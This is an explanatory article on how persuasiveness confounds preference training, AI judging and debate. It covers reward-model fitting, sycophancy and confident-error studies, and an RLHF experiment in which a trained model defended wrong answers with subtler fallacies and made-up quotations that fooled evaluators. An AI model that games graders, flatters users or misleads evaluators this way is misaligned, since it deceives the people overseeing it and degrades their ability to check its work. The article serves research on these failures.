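# Persuasiveness as a confound in preference training, AI judging and debate

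## Correct answers, persuasive answers and the training signal

In preference training, developers reward an AI model for answers that a grader approves of. For language models, this usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The grader may be a person, a model trained on people's choices, or a language model instructed to grade answers. Any of these graders can be wrong. They respond to good argument, confidence and neat layout, so they may approve a false answer that has these qualities. When they do, training teaches the model to convince the grader. The developers may not notice, because the approval they measure rises whether answers become more accurate or only more persuasive.

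Developers rely on verdicts because they have few other ways to supervise many tasks. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and the model can imitate the demonstration. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can judge the result on sight. A third, harder group consists of questions where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. For these questions, a grader has to rely on how convincing the answer is, so persuasiveness can do the most damage.

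### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps: developers collect human evaluations of a model's outputs, train a reward model to imitate those evaluations, and optimise the policy (the model in training) to score well with the reward model.

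The evaluations are often comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a number, r. A standard way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices with a formula:

P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, so the reward model learns about it only to the extent that it is reflected in people's choices. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them without a person having to read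 them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

An AI judge can do the grading instead. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) presents AI judging as a scalable alternative to expensive human annotation. The judge is a language model that receives the material and written instructions. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for instance, it reads a mathematics problem with a proposed solution and returns a score from 0 to 5. When developers use such judgments as the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

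Debate changes what the judge reads. In Irving and colleagues' version, two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge might choose Bali because it sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to be able to assess the last point in the exchange, and need not have thought of passports beforehand.

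The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. Because they expect human time to run short, they suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates, which reintroduces a reward model.

Later designs change the rules. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend, and the judge can interact with the debaters between turns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides.

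In consultancy, the baseline for debate, a single model argues for an answer before a judge, with no opponent. Ordinary preference training resembles consultancy more than debate, because the policy usually supplies both the answer and the argument for it.

### The true, human and proxy rewards

Three different quantities can go by the name of "reward" in these set-ups, and Wen and colleagues separate them.

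The true reward, R*, is what the developers actually want, which for a factual question is a correct answer. Establishing it typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. The human reward is what an individual evaluator approves, typically under time pressure, so it reflects that person's shortcuts and oversights. The proxy reward is the number used in training, for example the output of a reward model fitted to human comparisons. It approximates the human reward at lower cost, and it reflects the evaluators' weaknesses as well as their good judgement.

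Reward hacking means gaining a higher score by exploiting errors in the grader, without doing the intended task any better. How much harm it does depends on which rewards diverge. A policy may find answers that score well on the proxy reward but that people dislike. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that exploited ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and produced barely readable text. Anyone who reads such a summary can reject it. If the human reward also rises while the true reward does not, human checking no longer protects against the errors, because the checkers approve of them. This kind of hacking is harder to learn because the policy never receives the human reward during training, so whatever it learns from the proxy has to carry over to real people. That is plausible because the proxy's weaknesses came from people in the first place.

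When the judge is an AI, training may involve no human reward. The judge's verdict is then the proxy, and it should be compared with the truth.

Two measures compare a judge's verdicts with the truth. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. The judge-truth gap is the share of all answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. The two can differ widely. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 54 of those and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 25%, but the judge-truth gap is only 4 percentage points (64 accepted against 60 correct), because the six correct answers the judge rejected offset most of the ten wrong ones it accepted. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of an accurate judge. A gap that widens during training is more informative, because it shows that the share of answers accepted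 is growing faster than the share that are correct.

### A confound in one pair of answers

Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand. A test detects every case, but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. If a person chosen at random tests positive, how likely is it that they have the disease?

One answer reads only "About 2%". The other gives 95%, with the explanation that the test never misses a case and is wrong about only one healthy person in twenty, so a positive result has just a 5% chance of being wrong. It also includes the advice that nobody should ignore a result this strong.

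The short answer is right. Among a thousand people, one has the disease and about fifty healthy people also test positive, so a person who tests positive has about a one in fifty-one chance of having the disease. The long answer confuses the share of healthy people who test positive with the share of positive results that come from healthy people. A grader with only a minute could easily prefer the long answer.

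A confound is a second factor that varies with the factor under study, so an observer cannot tell which one produced the result. Here the two answers differ both in correctness and in how persuasive they are. The preference label records which answer won but not why.

Wrong labels of this kind do obvious harm, but correct labels can also mislead a reward model. People who know the answer often explain it better, so in a large set of comparisons the correct answer may usually be the better-argued one. A reward model that scored only how good the explanation looked would then predict the labels almost as well as one that scored correctness, and the data would do little to favour either. The difference matters when a policy is trained against the first kind of model, because the policy can raise its score on questions it cannot answer by improving its explanations.

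To separate correctness from persuasiveness, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other constant. For the medical question, this requires four answers, 2% and 95%, each with and without an argument. A grader that responds only to correctness accepts both versions of 2% and neither version of 95%. Hwang and colleagues use a simpler test, adding a persuasive sentence to a faulty mathematics solution without otherwise changing it, so a higher score cannot reflect better mathematics.

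### Persuasiveness, argument quality and polish

Persuasiveness is how much a text raises the chance that a grader accepts its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. It depends on the grader as well as the text. The case for 95%, for example, might convince a hurried reader but not a statistician.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, the oldest systematic account of persuasion and one still in use, lists three means by which a speech persuades. *Ethos* is the credibility the speaker conveys, *pathos* is the emotional state the speech produces in its hearers, and *logos* is the argument itself, or in his words "the proof, or apparent proof". In the medical example, a claim that a doctor had checked the figure would be ethos, a remark about how frightening a positive result is would be pathos, and the faulty reasoning from 5% to 95% is logos.

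Logos includes apparent proofs, so it is not the same as good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) describes the art of rhetoric, taken by itself, as neutral between true and false positions. Modern uses of the term "logos" are broader still. Hwang and colleagues classify as logos a claim that 93% of people agree with a solution, although such a claim gives little reason to trust a calculation.

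Computational linguists have a finer vocabulary. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument and drew from them a taxonomy of 15 dimensions, counting overall quality. According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), it is the most commonly adopted scheme in the field. Three dimensions sit at the top:

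- **Cogency**: the premises are acceptable, they bear on the conclusion, and together they give enough reason to draw it.
- **Reasonableness**: the argument helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering the objections one could expect.
- **Effectiveness**: the argument persuades its target audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement all contribute.

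Effectiveness is another name for persuasiveness. Argument quality, meaning how well the reasons support the conclusion, is mostly cogency, plus the part of reasonableness that concerns answering objections. The premises of the argument for 95% are true and relevant but not sufficient, because they leave out how rare the disease is. The argument also leaves unanswered the obvious objection that healthy people vastly outnumber the sick. The bare answer "About 2%" is correct but gives no reasons, so it has essentially no argument quality.

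A cogent argument can also end in a false conclusion. Wachsmuth and colleagues ask whether a premise is rationally worthy of belief, not whether it is true, because the truth is often unclear. *Cogency* (Vorobej, 2009) similarly ties cogency to what it is rational for a particular person to believe in a particular context. Someone who reasons carefully from a misprint in a textbook may argue cogently and still be wrong. Grading arguments more strictly therefore helps with fallacies, but it does not replace an independent check of whether the answer is correct.

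People also disagree about these qualities. For example, in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020), three annotators with advanced degrees in linguistics rated the effectiveness of a seemingly ironic defence of censorship 1, 5 and 2 out of 5. They disagreed less about its cogency, which they rated 4, 4 and 2.

Polish means only those features of wording and layout, such as length, headings and a confident tone, that a writer can change without changing the content. For example, writing "certainly 95%" instead of "95%" adds polish, but adding the number of healthy people who test positive changes the content and therefore the quality of the argument.

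### Sycophancy and deception

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user. If a user says the chance must be about 95% and the model replies "Yes, exactly", the reply may win approval without argument or polish because the user already held the view. Sycophancy and persuasion can both raise the reward humans give a wrong answer, but they call for different tests. An experimenter can detect sycophancy by changing the opinion the user states and checking whether the answer changes to match. To measure persuasiveness, the experimenter keeps the answer fixed and varies the case made for it.

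A speaker who deceives intentionally tries to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. Aristotle similarly wrote that moral purpose, not ability, distinguishes a sophist from others. Preference training can produce misleading answers without any such purpose. If the policy answers in many different ways and the grader approves the convincing answers, training makes those more common, whether or not anything in the model represents them as false.

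Wen and colleagues use the phrase "unintended sophistry" for misleading behaviour that emerges from RLHF. "Unintended" means that the developers did not set out to produce the behaviour. It leaves open what, if anything, the model intends.

### When persuasion tracks the truth

Much of what makes an answer persuasive also lets a grader find the truth, so developers should not simply strip out whatever persuades and grade what remains. The correct medical answer becomes far more persuasive with one added sentence saying that about fifty healthy people test positive for every sick one, because the reader can then check the answer. Similarly, putting the steps of a muddled proof in order may change only the presentation, but the clearer version can expose an error that the muddle hid.

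Aristotle held that true things are practically always easier to prove and to believe. Debate depends on a similar hope. If it works as Irving and colleagues intend, both debaters end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, so persuasive skill is part of the design. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the worry that, on some questions, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

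Cohen (2001) takes the middle position, which seems about right, that logical, dialectical and rhetorical merit often occur together but none guarantees another. The ratings that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected fit the claim that they often occur together. Across 304 texts from online debates, annotators' scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. This probably overstates the link, because the same people scored both qualities and a good general impression could have raised both scores. Nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' minds.

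A more workable aim is to keep the features that raise acceptance of correct answers more than acceptance of wrong ones, since these help a grader tell the two apart. Worked steps should often do this because they give the grader something to check. A confident tone may also help, as long as writers sound confident mainly when they know the answer. But a policy can easily learn to sound confident about everything, and then its tone no longer indicates whether an answer is correct. Worked steps are harder to fake, though the answer of 95% had them too.

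## How human preferences for persuasive writing enter a reward model

Developers train a reward model on people's choices, so if those people prefer persuasive writing, the model can learn to score it higher. Two studies from 2023 tested for this preference directly. Both used language models that are now long out of date, but the weaknesses they measured were mostly in the human graders.

### Well-written falsehoods

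In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) assembled 266 misconceptions. These ranged from ones that are easy to spot, such as the claim that vaccines are dangerous, to harder ones, such as the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that convincingly agrees with the user. To make the false reply as strong as possible, they had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

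Crowd-workers, five for each pair, then chose between the explained correction and the false reply, with no access to the internet. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers were onlookers and had not stated the misconception themselves, so the false reply was not flattering them. The study is about sycophancy, but this part of it is closer to a test of persuasion. (Some workers may have held the same misconception already, which would make the false reply easier to accept.)

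The researchers ran the same comparisons on the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic had trained this reward model partly on human choices. It scored the false reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

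Both corrections are true, so the explanation alone accounts for the better result. Readers are right to prefer an explained correction to a bare one, because they can check the explanation. But the same habit can also lead them to prefer an explained falsehood to a bare truth. The 95% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary answers, because the researchers picked each false reply for its high score with a similar reward model. It shows that a strong persuader can get falsehoods past the scoring, but it is weak evidence of how often the scoring is wrong about ordinary answers.

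Sharma and colleagues also studied ordinary preference data, where nobody had planted falsehoods. They took 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, which was more persuasive and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of unseen human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised the chance of being chosen, but GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, and persuasive answers may have misled it too.

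A regression like this doesn't show whether agreeing with the user was appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined hh-rlhf and two other human preference datasets using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the preference for agreement in the 2023 data may therefore be a preference for agreeing with people who are right. This does not weaken the misconception experiment, which was designed so that agreeing was wrong.

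### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how the tone of an answer affects human judgements of it. Several language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain, and a baseline set had no such instruction. Crowd-workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked each answer for errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

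| Tone the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, by the crowd-workers' count | By the authors' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd-workers reported more errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones, whereas the authors found fewer. The crowd-workers' error rate was a little over half the authors' rate for cautious answers and less than a tenth of it for assertive answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors but cannot explain why the crowd-workers reported more.

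The authors had a hypothesis about the result, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Crowd-workers earning 60 pence a pair would also miss errors whatever the tone of the answer, but low effort alone would not make them miss so many more in the confident answers.

An instruction had set the tone of these answers, so the crowd-workers were wrong to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. They also overlooked the complexity of the language, which would have helped them. In a parallel test, the authors found factual errors in 18.6% of answers written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, but the crowd-workers' estimates of the two error rates hardly differed.

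Graders miss many factual errors, and even the errors that people notice seem to count for little in the overall preferences that training usually relies on. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd-workers to mark errors in answers, and another to score the answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered a score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Scores also rose with how assertive an answer seemed (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply strike people as assertive.

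### What people say they value and what they reward

Most people say they want accurate answers when asked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares such statements with people's ratings of AI answers, using the public dataset PRISM. The dataset's 1,396 participants first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them, from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, the two highest of the seven qualities in the analysis. The participants then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

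Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points, other measured features being equal. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusals. Participants who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give detectably more weight to the text feature meant to measure it.

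The stand-in for factuality, the number of figures and capitalised words per hundred words, is very rough, so results based on it are not enough to conclude that people do not know what they want. Chen and colleagues also measured how strong other participants thought each model was on a given quality. With this measure, stated priorities did predict ratings. People who put more weight on factuality favoured models that others perceived as factual.

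Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct. A participant trying to reward factuality can therefore end up rewarding length.

In this dataset, much of the preference for longer answers was probably reasonable. The median answer was only 57 words long, so a longer one could often say more. By a rough automatic count, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings. But a policy trained on such ratings may learn that padding raises its reward as much as detail does, and the preference for length would then reward worse answers.

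### How fitting turns choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry formula is shorter when written with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x):

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Fitting minimises the sum of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labels, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 62 choose A. Raising A's reward relative to B's fits those 62 labels better and the other 38 worse. These effects balance when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.62, a reward gap of about 0.5. The reward model therefore reproduces how often people choose A, whatever their reasons.

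To see how persuasiveness gets into the score, imagine a grader who values correctness at 1 and persuasiveness at 1.5. For simplicity, an answer is either correct or wrong, and either polished enough to persuade or plain. This gives four possible answers:

| Answer | Correctness | Persuasiveness | Value to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong and polished | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
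| Correct and plain | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

If the grader's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong, polished answer beats the correct, plain one with probability σ(1.5 − 1) = σ(0.5), or about 62%. With enough comparisons of all four kinds, a reward model recovers the values in the last column up to an added constant, which cancels out in every comparison, so the reward includes the full persuasiveness bonus of 1.5.

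This grader cares about truth and, when two answers are equally polished, picks the correct one σ(1) = 73% of the time. A developer who checked them only on such pairs would think they were fairly good. Hiring more graders with the same weights does not help. If five of them vote independently between a wrong, polished answer and a correct, plain one, the majority picks the wrong answer 72% of the time, because voting averages out random slips but strengthens a bias that the graders share.

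Persuasiveness can also enter the reward when graders give it no weight, if correct answers are usually better written. Suppose graders choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, regardless of polish. Suppose also that in pairs where only one answer is polished, the polished answer is correct and the plain one wrong 80% of the time, and the reverse holds 20% of the time. Graders then choose the polished answer in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of these pairs. A reward model that can detect polish but not correctness will fit these labels best by giving polish a bonus of about 1.05 points. It will then score the wrong answer higher in every pair where only the wrong answer is polished.

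Real reward models can sometimes recognise correct answers, so the bonus they learn this way should be smaller. It should be largest on questions where they are least able to tell which answer is correct. Better graders would remove the first source of error but not this one.

### From scores to a policy

In RLHF, developers usually do not let the policy chase the reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the text fluent and limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward. The policy π then maximises

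average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how much that movement costs. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π(answer) is proportional to π_ref(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β)

The divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers, so the whole objective equals β times the average of log(π_ref × e^(r/β) / π) over those answers. Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and the distribution in the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals that distribution.

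For any two answers, training therefore multiplies the odds between them by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is their difference in reward. Suppose the starting model has only two possible answers, and gives the wrong, polished one 20% of the time and the correct, plain one 80% of the time. The difference in reward is 0.5, so with β = 0.5 the multiplier is e, about 2.7. The odds of the wrong answer rise from 1 to 4 to about 0.68 to 1, and its share rises from 20% to 40%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25 its share reaches 65%, and with β = 0.1 it reaches 97%, even though labelers preferred the wrong answer only 62% of the time.

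The result changes if the model can also write the correct, polished answer, which has the highest reward. Suppose the starting shares are 70% correct and plain, 20% wrong and polished, and 10% correct and polished. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the correct, polished answer 62% of the time, and the wrong answer's share falls slightly, to 17%. So the same reward can improve accuracy on questions where the model can write a correct, polished answer and lower it where the model's most persuasive answer is false. An average over easy and hard questions could hide the drop in accuracy on the hard ones.

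For their misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. This reduced sycophancy overall, but for the hardest misconceptions the chosen reply still endorsed the falsehood about 75% of the time. A scorer that always preferred truthful replies would have chosen a false one only about 25% of the time, when the sample contained nothing truthful. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a false reply above an available truthful one. Picking from samples doesn't change the model that produces them, so separate tests are needed to show whether training on human approval makes a policy more convincing when it is wrong.

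### Edited answers and the gap from human preferences

We cannot tell from the labels alone how much of a reward model's preference for a feature comes from people and how much comes from training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by editing answers to vary five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, any general effect of rewriting should largely cancel out. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

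The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, people tended slightly to choose responses without the added feature (an average correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), while a strong reward model tended to score responses with it higher (+0.36).

All four reward models had learned from the same collection of comparisons, so the researchers looked there for the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, graders had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. But when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people liked it less than this figure suggests. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that in ordinary data such features often occur together with other, uncontrolled features. For example, writers who know the subject may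 use more jargon, in which case the reward models learned to give it credit in the same way as polish in the calculation above.

The reward models were wrong to favour some of these features, but not necessarily others. The vagueness tests used research questions about language technology. A string of general claims is a worse answer to such questions, so a high score for it is an error. For list formatting, the tested models chose the formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose it too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. Lists can make an answer easier to read and check, so perhaps developers should want a reward model to prefer them.

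The result for length is harder to interpret because some edits also changed the content. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. A preference for that version could reflect the added information rather than the length. The human majority also shows only what people like. If people favour convincing errors, a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly would still be wrong.

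### A construction that pleases one comparison at a time

An edit can be as small as a single clause. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied sentences of the form "X rather than Y", which are now about seven times as frequent in natural language processing papers as in 2019. They suspected that preference training had encouraged the construction.

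In two datasets with human graders, the odds of an answer being chosen were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high if it contained the construction, after adjusting for length. In an otherwise even pair, the answer with the construction would be chosen about 58% and 55% of the time. Answers with the construction may have differed in other ways, so the next test isolated the clause.

One experiment used four reward models to score 424 sentences from papers, each containing a "rather than" clause. Each sentence was scored in three versions: as written, with the clause deleted, and with the clause replaced by one of the same length that made no contrast. Every reward model scored the original above the shortened version. The neutral clause produced between 54% and 70% of that gain, so most of the apparent preference for the construction was a preference for more text in that position. The original still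 scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher than the neutral version, depending on the reward model, which corresponds to winning 56% to 76% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. A difference in sentiment did not explain this remaining gap, but the content of the clause might, because the contrast states what a claim excludes and the neutral clause does not.

Whether this preference is a mistake depends on how much text the grader reads. Two experienced reviewers, who did not know which year each sentence came from, found only about one in ten contrasts from 2026 annoying. Yet each reviewer would find at least one annoying contrast in an estimated half of the 2026 papers. A single contrast in an answer can be good writing, and a grader who prefers it has made no error. The harm comes from repetition across a long text, which graders cannot see when they compare two short answers. Reasonable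 labels can therefore create a bad incentive even when no grader has been fooled.

The four reward models do favour the construction, but the evidence that such scores spread it into research papers is still weak. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training, and found the construction no more frequent after preference training than before. The four reward models also belong to one family.

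### Good writing that reward models miss

On stories, speeches and advertisements, reward models seem to reward good writing too little. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical faults or clear departures from the instructions, and rejected pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

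Four standard reward models, which give each text a single score, agreed with the annotators on 52.7% of pairs, barely better than chance. Reward models score as high as 95% on RewardBench, a common test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly learn to detect objective errors and do not capture the subjective qualities of writing.

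The figure is less reliable than it appears. Two of the four reward models have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error in the paper, but excluding both would raise the average only to about 55%. One of the four was built for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well. The texts were also only loosely matched for length, since the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

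Three other reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, did better, averaging about 65%. The best of them reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so those pairs do contain a signal that a reward model can detect. But it is unclear how much the written reasoning contributed, because the reward models also differed in their training, and several general-purpose language models that reason at length did no better than ordinary ones.

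The readers' preference is justified here, because style is a large part of what makes a story good. A reward model that ignores style fails to reward something of value. Together with the edited answers, the benchmark suggests that reward models pick up fairly crude features, such as length, lists and technical terms. These features can raise a score without improving the writing, and a policy can easily add them to any answer. The benchmark does not test what happens when style and correctness conflict, because errors were deliberately removed from it.

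### Repair by counterexample

If reward models learn to credit a feature because it often accompanies good answers, then adding bad answers with that feature to the training data should weaken the association. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this by taking training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and having GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They kept the rewritten answer labeled as rejected. Graders had already judged the original to be worse, so the method needs no new human labels as long as the rewrite does not improve the answer too much. The researchers then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary human comparisons.

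The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the edited version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 points and over jargon by 17.1, but over length by only 3.4. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

For the other two features, the repair slightly increased the reward models' disagreement with human preferences, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the repair, the models had chosen formatted answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. The counterexamples therefore had no excess to remove and pushed the scores further from human preferences. For sycophancy this may be an improvement, since the people in the study may have liked agreement more than they should. Testing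 that would require checking whether the user was right, not just comparing the scores with human preferences.

The method therefore requires researchers to decide which features a reward model should ignore, because the data don't determine this. Statistical corrections for length or style require the same decision. The decision is easy for vagueness in answers to research questions, but much harder for explanations, because they help readers if they are sound and mislead them otherwise.

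## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

A reward model that rewards polish could teach a policy to defend its errors better, or the policy could get most of its reward by answering more questions correctly. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF. People accepted far more of the wrong answers after training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. Another team later found defects in the experiment's code that probably explain much of the result on one of the two tasks.

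### The experiment

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

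For QuALITY, the researchers trained policies against two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send their own prompts to two models and vote for the better answer.

Too few human judgements of programs existed to fit a reward model for APPS, so the researchers instead rewarded the policy if its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between human verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

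In the final evaluation, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the QuALITY answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

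| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's headline figures are the 24.1-point rise in false positives on QuALITY with the task-specific reward, and the 18.3-point rise on APPS.

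A false-positive rate can rise even if no wrong answer becomes more convincing. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and graders accept 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. The false-positive rate is 38%. If training then corrects 50 of the obvious errors, the rate rises to 66%, even though graders now accept 33 wrong answers instead of 38. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

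With the task-specific reward, approval rose much less than the false-positive rate. The model was right only about half the time, so evaluators had probably also become less willing to approve its correct answers. After training, their verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The judge-truth gap widened by only about 6 points, so a developer who tracked that alone would have missed most of the drop in evaluators' accuracy.

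The evaluators were still trying. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evidence from APPS is weaker, though, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

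As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, this reward did not encourage better explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. How convincing reinforcement learning makes wrong answers therefore depends on what it rewards.

### How the wrong answers changed

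Before training, the model's errors were often easy to spot. It might defend one option at the start and the other at the end, or quote a passage unrelated to its claim. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler, and their invented evidence looked relevant. On a question about open-access publishing, for example, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

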